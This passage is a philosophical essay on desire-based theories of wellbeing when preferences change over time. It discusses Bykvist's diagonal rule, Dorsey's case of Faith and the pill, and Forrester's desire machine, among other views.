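Bykvist's rule, which he calls diagonalism, is that a period is good for a person if she favours it while living it, and bad for her if she disfavours it then. The stronger the attitude, the better or worse the period. So both periods are good for Vera, but her youth is better, by 4 to 2. The 1s make no difference. If old Vera favoured her old age with a strength of 5, it would be the better period, even if she had dreaded it when young.

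To compare the 4 with the 2, we have to compare strengths of feeling fifty years apart. But the diagonal rule often needs less information than Pettigrew's average does, because the neutral attitude gives Bykvist a common zero for both selves. If a person disfavours one period while living it and favours another while living that one, the second is better for her, and we don't need to know how strong either attitude is.

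Bykvist gives three arguments for the rule. The first is that it yields one stable answer, because Vera's 4 and 2 stay the same whatever age she is when she asks. This is an advantage over making the answer relative to her age, but other rules share it. Adding up each column, for example, would also give an answer that doesn't change with her age.

His second argument appeals to the idea that nothing can be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her at all. Philosophers call this the resonance constraint, and it is one of the main reasons for holding a desire theory. In *Well-Being at a Time*, Bradley (2016) defends a strict version for particular times. Things go well for someone at a time only if something that appeals to her then is also happening then. This excludes lapsed wishes, such as Frank's for rock. It also means that a girl who wants to be an astronaut gains nothing as a child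 from becoming one as an adult. Bradley asks whether anyone would say that her later success gave her a wonderful childhood, or that her childhood would have gone badly if she had failed.

Heathwood proposed much the same requirement. It is so close to the diagonal rule that someone who doubts the rule will probably doubt the requirement too. The real support comes from cases like the astronaut's. Bradley seems right about those, because we can tell whether a girl is having a good childhood without waiting to see how her life turns out.

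Bykvist's third argument concerns periods that a person can't imagine beforehand. A child may be too young to grasp what adult life is like, and as an old man he may no longer remember being a child. Two of the four cells in his table are then empty, so a rule that uses all four lacks two of its inputs. The diagonal rule can still be applied, because it only compares how he felt about his childhood as a child with how he feels about his old age now. This is an advantage in L. A. Paul's cases of transformative experience, though it helps people less before the event, since they still have to predict how they will feel.

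### Periods that both selves prefer

The diagonal rule can favour a period that the person never prefers. This looks like a mistake, because it seems natural that if someone prefers one period to another during both of them, the preferred period is better for him. Bykvist calls this principle pairwise dominance and gives numbers for which the diagonal rule violates it. We can apply them to Karl, who spends his twenties in the army and his thirties as a civilian.

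| | Towards his army years | Towards his civilian years |
|---|---|---|
| Karl as a soldier | −2 | −4 |
| Karl as a civilian | 4 | 2 |

As a soldier, Karl dislikes his life but dreads civilian life even more. As a civilian, he likes his life but looks back on the army with greater fondness. He prefers the army years at both times, so by pairwise dominance they are better for him. Bykvist thinks the civilian years are better, because Karl likes his life as a civilian and dislikes it as a soldier.

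Better information needn't remove the conflict between Karl's earlier and later preferences. If he values his army years only on the condition that he liked them at the time, remembering how much he disliked them might make him less fond of them. But if military service is one of his ideals, he may value those years regardless of how he felt at the time.

Pairwise dominance also leads to a cycle when a life has three periods.

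| | Towards period 1 | Towards period 2 | Towards period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In period 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| In period 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| In period 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In periods 1 and 2, the person prefers period 1 to period 2, so period 1 is better for her than period 2. In periods 2 and 3, she prefers period 2 to period 3, so period 2 is better than period 3. But in periods 3 and 1, she prefers period 3 to period 1, so each period is better than one of the others and worse than the other, and none is best. All three are equally good under the diagonal rule, because she gives each period a 2 while living it.

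A defender of dominance could avoid the cycle by counting one period as better than another only if the person prefers it at every time in her life, not only during the two periods compared. None of the three periods would then count as better than another, because in each comparison she prefers one period at two times and the other at the third. But this weaker principle still implies that the army years are better for Karl, because his table has only two periods. The case against dominance therefore depends mainly on whether we agree with Bykvist about Karl. Karl would presumably have been glad to hear, as a soldier, that he would one day like his life, which supports Bykvist's view.

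In another of Bykvist's cases, a person first favours both periods of her life with a strength of 20 and later disfavours both with a strength of 20, as a cheerful woman might if she became deeply embittered. She never prefers either period to the other, yet the first is clearly better for her. A rule based only on which period she prefers can't account for this, because the change is in how much she likes her life altogether.

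### What diachronic desires add to a life

Hare had already singled out the attitudes on the diagonal, which correspond to his now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, quotes Hare's requirement that we should always have an overriding preference now for maximising the fulfilment of these two kinds. Hajdin remarks that introducing this requirement can easily seem ad hoc. The requirement is also odd because an overriding preference now about what happens later is itself partly a now-for-then preference. Hare doesn't seem to have considered the restriction final. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* quotes his belief that a full account would give weight to all preferences.

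Bykvist restricts himself to the diagonal only for temporal wellbeing, which is how well off a person is at a particular time. He thinks the same restriction would be implausible for lifetime wellbeing, which is how good a person's whole life is for them, because people care about how their lives unfold. He wants to work hard before he receives gratitude, for example, and he would rather have a relationship that starts badly and ends well than the reverse. If only synchronic attitudes counted, reversing the order of a life's moments would not change how good the life was for the person, provided they liked each moment just as much.

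Bykvist gives several cases in which a diachronic attitude seems to matter. A child who hates growing up in hardship longs for a fulfilling life and eventually gets one. An author finishes her great work and falls into a coma just before the manuscript is sent off for publication. The depressed artist from the first section comes to value her achievements when she is old. He thinks that getting what they wanted, or coming to see the past in a better light, should count for something in each of these lives. But he doesn't think this makes the hardship or the depression any less bad at the time.

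He distinguishes three versions of the theory to explain how both can be true. Suppose the author finishes her book in March and her publisher releases it in September.

On the attitude version, her desire for publication is good for her because it is satisfied. She had the desire in March, so the benefit belongs to March. On the object version, the publication is good for her because she wanted it, so the benefit belongs to September, when she is unconscious. On the satisfaction version, the combination of her wanting the book to come out and its coming out is good for her, and that combination isn't contained in either month.

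The three versions give the same dates for synchronic attitudes, because the person has the attitude while its object is happening. All three can therefore accept the diagonal rule for these attitudes. The first two run into a problem when they also count diachronic attitudes. Bykvist argues that they have to put the benefit at a particular time, where it can cancel out how the person felt about her life then.

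He shows this with two more sets of numbers. In the first, a woman dislikes her childhood while living it (−2) and looks forward to adulthood (2). As an adult she likes her life (4) but dislikes her childhood just as strongly (−4). On the attitude version we add up what she feels at each time, and both totals are zero, so her life hasn't improved. In the second, a woman dislikes her childhood (−2) and dreads adulthood (−4), but as an adult she is glad of both her childhood (2) and her adulthood (4). On the object version we add up the attitudes towards each period, and again both totals are zero. Yet each woman dislikes her life as a child and likes it as an adult, which the diagonal rule counts as an improvement.

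The satisfaction version avoids the problem because a diachronic satisfaction doesn't have to belong to either period. Bykvist suggests that such a satisfaction gives the life a better overall structure, which is good for the person without being good for her at any particular moment. This structure might have no date, or its date might be the time of the desire and the time of its object taken together, even if decades separate them.

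Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, raises a difficulty for dates of the second kind, which are divided times. Duncan Purves, who defends them, compares them to the time of a class that meets on Mondays and Fridays. Choo replies that part of the class takes place on Monday and part on Friday, so part of the benefit should presumably fall at each time too. Bykvist can avoid this difficulty by choosing his first option, which gives the benefit no date.

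Choo would still object that some of these benefits do occur at a particular time. In one of his examples, Helen enjoys karaoke at university without caring how well she sings. At fifty she takes up singing seriously and wants it to be true that she sang well at university. If she did, Choo thinks she benefits at fifty, even if she never finds out. But he thinks a desire about the future brings no benefit if the person has lost it by the time it is fulfilled. Gary wants at twenty-one to live in Japan, loses interest, and moves there at thirty only because his employer sends him. Choo's rule is plausible for Gary, but it also implies that the author gains nothing from the publication of her book. She hasn't lost interest in the way Gary has, and Bykvist's view can at least allow that she benefits.

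Van Weelden (2018), in *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value*, defends the object version on other grounds. If Ronnie wants to dance, the dancing appeals to him, not the more complicated fact that he wants to dance and is dancing. A theory that bases people's good on what they care about should therefore imply that the dancing is good for him. Van Weelden thinks the object and satisfaction versions may agree completely about how well off people are and still differ about what is good for them and why. This is a fair point about what Ronnie values, but it doesn't explain when the author benefits from her book, which is where Bykvist thinks the object version falls short.

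Bykvist's own view has an awkward consequence. An ambitious woman might always want the next thing and lose interest in it once she has it. She wants a degree, then a company, then a seat in parliament, and gets them all, but by the time each arrives she is indifferent to her life as it is. By the diagonal rule, none of her moments is good for her, yet her life contains many satisfied desires. Bradley admits that his similar view allows, in principle, an excellent life with no good moments, and he finds this less than ideal. Heathwood's requirement would avoid this, but Bykvist can't apply it to whole lives without giving up the author's case.

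He also leaves open how much diachronic desires should count in a whole life. He suggests it may depend on how long the person had the desire, how it arose, how closely connected she is to the self who had it, and how valuable its object is. This brings back much of the weighing that the diagonal rule avoided. Frank's wife can now say that easy listening will make the evening better for him. But if his wish for rock was unconditional, granting it might still improve his life as a whole, and she can't use the diagonal rule to work out by how much.

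### Moreno's two questions

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that Bykvist conflates the question of how well off a person is during a period with the question of how good that period is for her. Moreno doesn't think the diagonal rule answers either question.

The argument starts with objects rather than times. A woman receives a watch and a ring when she is young and keeps both all her life. When young, she values the watch at 10 and the ring at −5. When old, she values the watch at −3 and the ring at 7. To find how well the two objects together suit her when she is young, we add 10 and −5. To find how good the watch is for her over her whole life, we add 10 and −3. Both questions are reasonable, and we don't have to choose between them.

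Moreno then applies the same numbers to a life with an adventurous youth and a quiet old age. A person has attitudes about a period of her life and also has attitudes during it, so the two questions are easy to confuse.

| | Youth | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well off she is then (rows) | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| How good the period is for her (columns) | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Diagonal rule | 10 | 7 | 17 |

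The rows give the result of the attitude version, and the columns give the result of the object version. Moreno points out that the rows and columns always add up to the same lifetime total, which makes moving from periods to whole lives simpler than it is for Bykvist.

She can also find an improvement in the two lives he used against these versions. The woman who dislikes her childhood both as a child and as an adult is equally well off at both times, but her adulthood is a much better period, at 6 compared with −6 for her childhood. The woman who comes to be glad of everything has two equally good periods, but she is better off as an adult, at 6 compared with −6 as a child.

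Moreno thinks the diagonal rule appeals to us because we misread the other two cells. Suppose someone loves grapes now and knows she won't like them when she is old. She may say she is in favour of having grapes in old age, but she only means that she would enjoy some now. She doesn't care what her older self eats. Moreno calls such attitudes counterfactual. If the diachronic attitudes in a table are all of this kind, each self is happy to leave the other alone, and only the diagonal matters. But if young Vera really minds that she will end up in a garden, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when we ask how well off she is.

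Moreno is right that "Which period is better for you?" is ambiguous, and Bykvist does move between the two questions without comment. Her explanation fits many ordinary cases, including a lot of changes in taste, but it doesn't fit the astronaut. The girl wants to be an astronaut when she grows up; she isn't imagining how nice it would be to go into space at the age of eight. Most of us still don't think her later success made her childhood any better.

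Moreno could say that the girl's hopes made her childhood better. She says something similar about the woman who dislikes her childhood but looks forward to adulthood, whose knowledge and hope of a better time might have made that childhood worth living. But a hope can cheer someone up while she has it, whether or not it comes true. Bykvist makes a similar point about someone who is pleased today that her past went well. She feels the pleasure in the present, so the diagonal rule can count it if she cares about feeling it.

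The same problem affects an example that Moreno gives to show that her first question matters in practice. Suppose we want to visit someone when she is worst off, so that we can comfort her. Moreno thinks we should look at the rows. But suppose the author is happy in March, with her book finished, and a fire will destroy the manuscript after she falls into the coma. If she likes her life in March with a strength of 1 and the loss of the book counts for −2, her total for March is −1. Yet she doesn't know about the fire, so she doesn't need comforting in March. The diagonal rule, which gives March a 1, is the better guide for a visitor.

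Moreno's challenge is harder to answer when put in terms of distance. According to Bradley, Dorsey asks why a desire's distance in time from its object should matter if its distance in space doesn't. Bradley replies that if we want to know how things are going for someone now, it isn't arbitrary to look only at what is happening now. But he is troubled by his own case of a man stranded in Antarctica who wants the Yankees to win the World Series and has lost track of the months. The Yankees win in October. On Bradley's view, the man benefits if it is October but not if it is September or November, although he can't tell the difference. Bradley suspects that enjoyment rather than desire is what matters at a time, which would return us to Brandt's view. This case is less of a problem for Bykvist, since his table is about a person's attitudes to his own life, but it does suggest that the diagonal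 rule appeals partly because people usually enjoy the periods they favour.

Moreno's second question also has a practical example. We must decide which of two lives to create, and the second differs from the first only in having an extra period in which the person has new values. Moreno argues that the choice depends on how good the extra period would be as an object of all the person's attitudes, and that the column for that period gives the difference between the two lifetime totals. The column gives this difference only if the new self has no attitudes towards the other periods. Suppose we add a third period to a life with a total of 9. The two earlier selves each value the new period at 1, and the new self values it at 3, so its column comes to 5. But if the new self also values each of the earlier periods at −4, the lifetime total falls from 9 to 6. The extra period is then good for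 the person by Moreno's test but makes her life worse by Moreno's total, because adding it also creates a self who dislikes the rest of her life.

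## Choices that decide which desires a person will have

Moreno imagines creating a life for someone else, but people also make choices that determine their own later desires. Pettigrew points out that people sometimes know this beforehand, as they may when deciding whether to become a parent. Frank's taste in music would have changed whatever his wife did, so she only had to work out what he would like at the party. A prospective parent, however, has to consider two sets of later desires, one for each choice, and only one set will exist.

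### The fiddler and the marriage

*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (Bykvist 2007) describes a philosopher who can either take a teaching post at Oxford or move to Sweden and play the folk fiddle for a living. He will come to prefer whichever life he chooses. If he chooses Oxford, he will also come to feel that polska tunes were never for him.

In Bykvist's other example, a woman, Anna, is considering marriage. If she marries, she will adopt perfectionist ideas about marriage, find that her own falls short and prefer to be single. If she stays single, her standards will be less exacting and she will prefer to be married. Anna will wish she had chosen differently whatever she does, whereas the philosopher will be glad of either choice. So neither of them can decide by asking which choice they would later endorse, even if they can predict their preferences perfectly.

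The problem also affects theories on which a life is good for someone when it is objectively worthwhile and they endorse it. If marriage and single life are equally worthwhile, Anna's preference is a natural tiebreaker, but she still needs to know which of her preferences to use.

### Two principles that conflict

Bykvist uses a table like his earlier one for times, but with possible lives in place of times. Each row gives the attitudes the person would have if she led a particular life, and each column is for the life those attitudes are about. He assumes that the lives are equally long, that her attitudes are towards each life as a whole, and that they never change during a life. These assumptions set aside the conflicts between young and old selves.

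The table includes a zero because Bykvist counts a thing as good for people if they favour it, and gives zero to things they are neutral about. Preferring a thing to its absence isn't enough to make it good for us. Most people prefer not having a headache to having one, but they don't see the absence of a headache as positively good. If the preference were enough, we could improve our lives by acquiring a strong wish to avoid headaches we weren't going to get.

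Suppose a woman called Clara would prefer being married whether or not she married. The numbers come from Bykvist, who doesn't attach them to a story.

| | Towards married life | Towards single life |
|---|---|---|
| Clara if she marries | 0 | −2 |
| Clara if she stays single | 8 | 6 |

Two principles seem to apply to her. The first is that any life she would favour while leading it is good for her, and no other life is. The second, which Bykvist calls dominance, is that if she would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the first is better for her. They lead to a contradiction:

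1. If Clara marries, she will be neutral about her life, so married life is not good for her.
2. If she stays single, she will favour her life, so single life is good for her.
3. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so married life is not better.
4. But she would prefer married life in either case, so by dominance it is better.

The contradiction would remain if we multiplied or divided the numbers in the bottom row by a hundred, because it doesn't depend on comparing the strength of Clara's feelings in one life with their strength in the other. Doubting whether a married person's 6 means the same as a single person's 6 therefore doesn't resolve it.

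In *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?* (2010), Bykvist finds a similar conflict between the claim that our desires determine what is good for us and the claim that we must prefer what is better for us. Clara's case is also a problem for this pair of claims, because the single life seems better for her, but she would not prefer it whichever life she led.

### Better-informed desires

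Bykvist argues that Clara's possible selves might disagree about marriage even if they knew all the facts, because what they wanted would still depend on their character, and marriage may change Clara's character.

Suppose Clara also knew how her attitudes would change. As in Karl's case, this might put her off marriage if she wanted to be married only on the condition that she would still want it later, but not if her wish expressed an ideal. She may believe that marriage is sacred and want to be married even if she would feel indifferent to it.

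A theorist could make all of Clara's possible selves agree by defining her ideal desires as desires for whatever is objectively desirable. But then her desires would not determine what is good for her, because objective desirability would already do so. And if two lives were equally desirable, her ideal self would be indifferent between them, so her preferences could no longer break the tie.

### Relative verdicts and actual desires

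We could avoid the contradiction by making each verdict relative to a set of attitudes. Neither life is good for Clara relative to the attitudes she would have if she married, and both are good for her relative to those she would have if she stayed single. Bykvist regards this as a last resort, because we want to know what is good for Clara, not only what is good for her relative to a set of attitudes. A more practical objection is that married life is better relative to either set, so if Clara goes by these comparisons, she will give up a life she would like for one she would feel nothing about.

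Another proposal is to go by the person's actual desires, the ones he has in the life he ends up leading. The academic life is then better for the philosopher if he goes to Oxford, and the fiddler's life is better for him if he goes to Sweden. One of Bykvist's objections is clearest in Anna's case. If she marries, her actual preferences make the single life better for her, but if she had stayed single, her preferences would have made it worse than marriage. Bykvist thinks a life can't be better for someone if it would not be better for her to lead it.

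His other objection is that the philosopher would have to know which choice he is going to make before he could find out which one is right. Once he believed he was going to Oxford, there would be no point in deliberating about whether to go. He could not decide by looking instead for a choice that would turn out best if he made it, because he has two of those. Anna has no such choice, although we still want to say there is something she should do.

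A defender of actual desires could use the desires people have in the real world to judge every life they might have led, so that the verdict no longer changes with the life being discussed. But we sometimes compare two lives that a child who was never conceived might have had, and that child has no real-world desires. Also, if the philosopher really goes to Oxford, we would use his tastes as an academic to judge how well off he would have been as a fiddler, and it is hard to see why we should, since as a fiddler he would have had tastes of his own.

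### Counting only preferences

Economists often don't assume that a life is good or bad in itself, and ask only which of two lives a person prefers. They can then drop the first principle and keep dominance, which implies that Clara should marry. A defender of this advice can say that if she stays single, she will regret it.

Bykvist answers with a case that contains no regret. It is like the case of the cheerful woman who became embittered, but it compares possible lives instead of periods within one life. In one life a woman would rate both lives at −20, and in the other she would rate both at 20. She is indifferent between them whichever life she leads, so someone who counts only preferences has to call them equally good, even though she would hate one and love the other. This seems to me a decisive objection to using preferences alone, though it leaves open whether they should have some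 influence. Dominance also produces cycles when there are three possible lives, as it did with the three periods in the last section.

We could instead add up all the numbers in a column, so that the value of a life depends on what every possible self thinks of it. In the case without regret, both columns add up to zero, so the lives again come out equal. Bykvist gives a further example in which a third self's opinions cause trouble. Whichever of two lives a man led, he would rate the first at 0 and the second at 20. In a third possible life, he would rate the first at 50 and the second at 5. The first life therefore scores higher, by 50 to 45, because of what he would think in a life we are not comparing, even though he would prefer the second in either of the two we are.

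### Regret

Perhaps we should start with how much people like the life they lead and subtract a penalty for regret. In a simple version that Bykvist considers, the penalty is the gap between how they rate their own life and how they rate the life they would most like to have had. Clara's single life is then worth 6 − 2 = 4, and her married life, which she would not regret, is worth 0. This looks sensible, since it takes account of her regret and still implies that she should stay single.

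The trouble comes when people can imagine something much better. Suppose again that a man would rate one life at 0 and another at 20, whichever of them he led. If he led the second, but not if he led the first, he would also long for a third life, which he would rate at 100.

| | Rating of his own life | Penalty for regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First life | 0 | −20 | −20 |
| Second life | 20 | −80 | −60 |

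The life he would love ranks below the one he would be indifferent to, and the third life may not be possible for him. A smaller penalty would avoid this result, but the problem would return if 100 were replaced with some other number.

Bykvist also thinks that the penalty counts regret twice. He borrows an example from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie, in which a man is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never writing a book that did justice to his best ideas. The regret matters to how well off he is, but the numbers in the table represent his attitude to his life as a whole, including the regret, so they should already reflect it.

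A theorist might say that the frustration of Clara's preference is itself bad for her, whether or not she feels regret. Bykvist asks how the absence of a better life could make things worse for her if it causes no unwanted feelings. This is an odd question from a desire theorist, since most desire theories allow that frustration can be bad for people who never feel it. His better reply is that missing a good thing is not the same as suffering a bad one. If Clara stays single, she misses a life she would rate at 8, but she still has one she rates at 6.

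### Asking each self about its own life

Bykvist solves the problem by keeping the first principle and rejecting dominance. He compares two lives by how much the person would favour each one if she led it. These are the numbers on the diagonal, so the rule is the counterpart of his diagonal rule for times. He thinks Bricker had something similar in mind.

Clara should stay single, because her single life scores 6 and her married life scores 0. On the numbers Bykvist uses for a case like Anna's, Anna would disfavour her married life at −2 and favour her single life at 6, so she should also stay single, even though she will then wish she had married. If the philosopher would be neutral about his life in Oxford and favour his life in Sweden at 8, he should choose Sweden. None of these verdicts depends on what the person goes on to do.

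As with periods of a life, we need to compare strengths of feeling only when the person would favour both lives or disfavour both. Bykvist points out that we often make such comparisons, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He adds that we could measure how much people favour a life by how far they prefer it to something they are neutral about. Comparing favourings then means comparing the sizes of preferences, which anyone who relies on preferences alone must also do. His rivals are therefore no better off, but this argument doesn't give the philosopher a way to make the comparison before he has moved.

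Bykvist's earlier paper, *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), presents the same idea as an account of what it is prudent to do. In *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'* (2007), McKerlie agrees with the broad solution, that prudence requires us to create the future self with the higher wellbeing. But people can accept this and still disagree about how to measure wellbeing. McKerlie discusses a man who would prefer being married whether he married or stayed single, but who would hate his life if he married and love it if he didn't. Bykvist thinks it is obvious that this man should stay single. McKerlie suggests that Bykvist may be assuming that comparative preferences have no weight against how much people like or dislike the life they have.

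That assumption is easier to doubt when the two diagonal numbers are equal. In one of Bykvist's tables, a person would rate her own life at 5 whichever of two lives she led. In the first life she would rate the second at 2, and in the second she would rate the first at 10. The diagonal rule makes the lives equally good, although in the second she would always wish she were living the first. Bykvist can reply that the second 5 already takes this longing into account. If it does, he is right, but few people could long for another life that much and still like their own just as well.

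His rule also assumes that all the attitudes in the table are equally rational, informed and autonomous, and it would be much less attractive without that assumption. If Clara would love married life only because her husband had lied to her and cut her off from her friends, few people would take her high rating at face value. Bykvist leaves it to each theory to say which attitudes count as rational, informed and autonomous. The answer matters a great deal when the choice is whether to change one's desires directly.

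### Faith and the pill

Dorsey raises this question in *Preferences and Prudential Reasons* (2018) and again in his book *A Theory of Prudence* (2021). In his example, Faith is a highly regarded Air Force pilot who has long wanted to be an astronaut. She can either take the last set of tests and become one, or take a pill that will permanently make her prefer being a highly regarded pilot who stays on Earth.

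If the new desire would be as strong as the old one, the diagonal rule makes the two lives equally good. Dorsey agrees that she would be equally well off either way, but he thinks it would be imprudent of her not to become an astronaut. We can't explain the imprudence by saying that desires are hard to change, because the pill is certain to work. Counting only ideal desires wouldn't help either, since we can suppose that the pill changes those too.

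Dorsey's solution is to deny that prudence is about getting the highest level of wellbeing. He distinguishes a person's welfare score, which is how well off she is, from her prudential ordering, a ranked list of the things that would benefit her. On a desire theory, the list ranks the things she wants by how much she wants them. Dorsey holds that her reasons come from the goods on the list, not from the score. Faith's list includes being an astronaut but not staying a pilot.

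It would be on her list if she took the pill. But Dorsey argues that a fact can't count in favour of an act if it would be a reason only because the person performed that act. The pill only turns something Faith already has into a good. He calls taking it "aprudent", meaning that there is no prudential reason for or against it. If she takes it, her mistake is failing to become an astronaut.

Dorsey gives past and future desires as much weight as present ones, so his view isn't a version of the present-aim theory. He leaves out only desires that depend on the choice itself. If Faith were going to lose interest in space at fifty whatever she did, that loss of interest would count.

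### Good reasons to change a desire

Several critics object that people often have prudential reasons to change what they want. In *Hidden Desires*, Yu (2022) describes someone who prefers Japanese food and has never had Burmese food, but would love it if she tried it. A second person wants to be a violinist but has no talent for music, and would be poor and miserable if he tried. He is good at engineering and would be happy as an engineer. A third badly wants to be taller and could spare himself a lifetime of frustration by coming to want the height he has.

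Dorsey has an answer to at least the first two. The diner presumably already wants to enjoy her meals, and the violinist already wants to be happy and solvent. Dorsey can therefore recommend the restaurant and the engineering degree without counting any desire that the choice would create.

Christopher Frugé's review, *Dale Dorsey, A Theory of Prudence*, describes someone who neither values nor disvalues gardening, realises that her life would improve if she came to value it, and sets out to do so. Many people acquire hobbies in this way, and the choice seems prudent even though she does not yet value gardening. Frugé shares Dorsey's worry about people who give up what they care about for something easier, but this person gives up nothing by adding gardening to her existing interests.

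Dorsey could still say that the gardener already wants more enjoyment. Heathwood rules out this kind of reply in *From the Perspective of Prudence, Is It Just as Reasonable to Change* (2024). Steven has severe depression and will live in Fargo, North Dakota, for the rest of his life. Two drugs would cure him completely, but one would also make him prefer cold weather and the other warm weather. He doesn't care now about the weather, or even about whether he will later live in a climate he likes. He should obviously take the drug that will make him like the cold, but his only reason to choose it is a preference he won't have unless he takes it.

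In a footnote to the 2018 article, Dorsey discusses people who could swap a mere whim that they can't satisfy for a wish that they can. He suggests that welfare scores might give people very weak reasons, which matter when no substantial good is at stake. Steven's weather and the gardener's hobby seem to be cases of this kind. If Dorsey accepts this concession, he can recommend the right drug and still tell Faith to refuse the pill.

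### Thinking a little longer

The concession doesn't help with Heathwood's other objection. Suppose there is no pill, but Faith would come to prefer being a pilot if she thought about her decision a little longer. She already has all the relevant information and can imagine both careers fully, so the extra thought wouldn't make her wiser. Being a pilot would just appeal to her in a way it hadn't before. On Dorsey's view, she has more reason to become an astronaut at once than to keep thinking, because her preference for being a pilot would depend on her choice to keep thinking. Heathwood finds this hard to believe.

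He suspects that three features of the original case bias us in favour of space. People dislike the idea of a mind-altering pill, Faith has wanted to be an astronaut for a long time, and being an astronaut seems a greater achievement. To remove all three, he describes a man called Riesen, who has to paint his new house white or grey and has never thought about house colours before. Riesen now prefers white but would prefer grey if he thought about it for longer, and he will always be glad of whichever colour he picks. Dorsey seems committed to saying that Riesen should choose white now. Heathwood thinks, surely rightly, that it doesn't matter which colour Riesen chooses.

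Heathwood concludes that fitting one's desires to the world is just as prudent as fitting the world to one's desires. He adds that those who disagree about Faith need not follow Dorsey in separating prudence from wellbeing. Sidgwick described a view on which a man's future good is what he would now want if he could accurately foresee and imagine the results of every course open to him. Faith now wants to be an astronaut, so on this view that life would be better for her. But the view also makes a person's future wellbeing depend on her present tastes, even after those tastes have changed, which is hard to accept in the fiddler's case.

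### Desires that the story leaves out

Yu thinks most of us are right about Faith and that desire theorists can agree with us. We naturally assume she has other desires that the story doesn't mention. She probably wants to keep an ambition that has become part of who she is. She may also not want to change her mind by artificial means, or may want a meaningful life in which she works towards a goal and reaches it. Any of these desires would give her a reason to refuse the pill.

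Yu gives each of the two career desires a strength of 5 and supposes that Faith also has a desire of strength 3 to keep her ambition.

| | Become an astronaut | Take the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Desire for the career she ends up with | 5 | 5 |
| Desire to keep her ambition | 3 | −3 |
| Total | 8 | 2 |

A critic could reply that the pill might also create an opposite desire, to be rid of the old ambition. If that desire also had a strength of 3, the pill would score 5, still less than 8. The two options would be equal only if the desire had a strength of 6. Yu accepts that prudence would then favour neither option, and suggests that Faith might still have a reason of self-respect to honour her commitments.

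These sums leave out how long each desire lasts. If the pill also removed Faith's wish to keep her ambition, that wish would disappear almost as soon as she acted against it, whereas the opposite wish could last for the rest of her life. In every later year, she would have fulfilled desires worth 5 + 3 = 8, the same as she would have as an astronaut. Yu's difference reappears only if we count a wish Faith no longer has, and counting it would also bring back Frank's claim to rock and roll.

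Still, Yu's explanation works well for the case as most readers imagine it. It also fits Heathwood's examples, since people rarely object to changing their minds by thinking. Yu and Heathwood agree about cases without the extra desires. Yu imagines a small child who wants chocolate ice cream and could either have it or come to want vanilla just as much and have that, and neither would be better for her.

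### The desire machine

In *The Desire Machine*, Forrester (2024) considers a change that would leave a person with many more fulfilled desires. He adapts the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that simulates any experience a person wants. Forrester's machine leaves the world as it is and alters the person's brain so that she wants everything that actually happens. She then returns to her ordinary life. Nothing frustrates her any more, but she has no motive to change anything and becomes lethargic.

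Desire theorists can refuse Nozick's machine because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by merely having the experience of writing one. This objection doesn't apply to Forrester's machine, since the person in it really gets what she wants. On a simple desire theory, she would be better off than almost anyone alive.

We could judge a change in a person's desires by the desires she has before it or by those she has afterwards. Forrester argues that judging by the earlier desires would rule out nearly every change. People tend to bring about what they want, so if they lose a desire, what they wanted becomes less likely to happen. By that standard, we should never have given up the desires we had as children.

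Forrester is right about many unconditional ambitions, including some that people are glad to have outgrown, but he overstates his claim a little. A man who wants coffee tomorrow morning only if he still feels like it loses nothing if he stops wanting it. An old desire can also give someone a reason to replace it, as it did for MacIntosh's prisoner, who could shorten his sentence by coming to care about keeping agreements.

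If we judge by the new desires, each option is best according to the desire it would produce. Forrester suggests that we might break the tie by asking which desire is easier to fulfil. Someone who could come to want either a trip to Mars or a woodworking bench should then choose woodworking. But the easiest desires to fulfil are those that are already fulfilled, so by the same rule we should choose the machine.

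Forrester thinks Bykvist's diagonal rule resembles this second approach. Bykvist could reply that his rule compares only autonomous attitudes, and that surgery doesn't produce those. He would then have to explain why a move to Sweden does, since years among folk musicians would change the philosopher's tastes mostly by habit, without giving him any argument for the fiddle.

Yu's appeal to hidden desires helps only up to a point. Most people would hate to become so passive, which counts against the machine. But the machine can give them any number of new desires that the world already fulfils, and Yu accepts that new desires can outweigh old ones if they are strong enough.

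### Coherent and fitting desires

A desire theorist could allow only changes that make a person's desires more coherent. For example, the person should not want incompatible things or things she knows to be impossible, and she should want the means to her ends. These changes are usually small and start from what she already wants, so they would not lead her to enter the machine.

Forrester doubts that this can work. People revise their beliefs to fit new observations, but it is unclear what they would revise their desires to fit. Dorsey has proposed using people's judgements of a life they have actually lived. But the person in the machine would judge her life to be excellent, and each of us has only one life to judge from. Coherence also rules out too much, since an adult's desires are hardly a coherent extension of those she had at five, and too little, since someone with no desires at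 all is perfectly coherent. And even if incoherence were a reason not to enter the machine, it wouldn't show that the person inside was badly off. Forrester thinks she is, so he doesn't want to separate prudence from wellbeing either.

His own answer is that desires can be more or less fitting, just as fear is more or less fitting depending on how dangerous its object is. A desire represents its object as good, and it fits to the extent that the object is desirable. The more fitting a desire is, the more its fulfilment benefits the person. In the machine, she would want every injustice that takes place, so getting what she wanted would do her little or no good.

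This means giving up the idea that people's desires alone determine what is good for them. Forrester stresses that it doesn't mean holding everybody to one standard. For example, it is fitting for his dog to want dog food, but not for him to want it.

The answer may not be strong enough, because Forrester allows that unfitting desires might still count for something. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, an ordinary person's desires have an average fit of 0.8 and most of those she would have in the machine have a fit of 0.01. If all the desires are equally strong and she has a hundred fulfilled desires outside, they are worth 80. In the machine, she would need only 8,000 fulfilled desires to match that, and she would have far more, because she would want everything that happens in the world. To conclude that she should stay out, Forrester has to say that most of these desires count for nothing,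 or that some of them make her worse off.

A smaller machine might also affect only perfectly fitting desires. Steven's drug is such a machine, because it makes him like the weather he is going to get, and he is right to take it. For Faith, Forrester's view supports the tests over the pill only if being an astronaut is more desirable for her than being a pilot. Heathwood set aside the thought that it is more desirable as a distortion, because a pure desire theory cannot accommodate it, but on Forrester's view it could be Faith's best reason to refuse the pill.

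## How scoring by present or past wants rewards keeping them fixed

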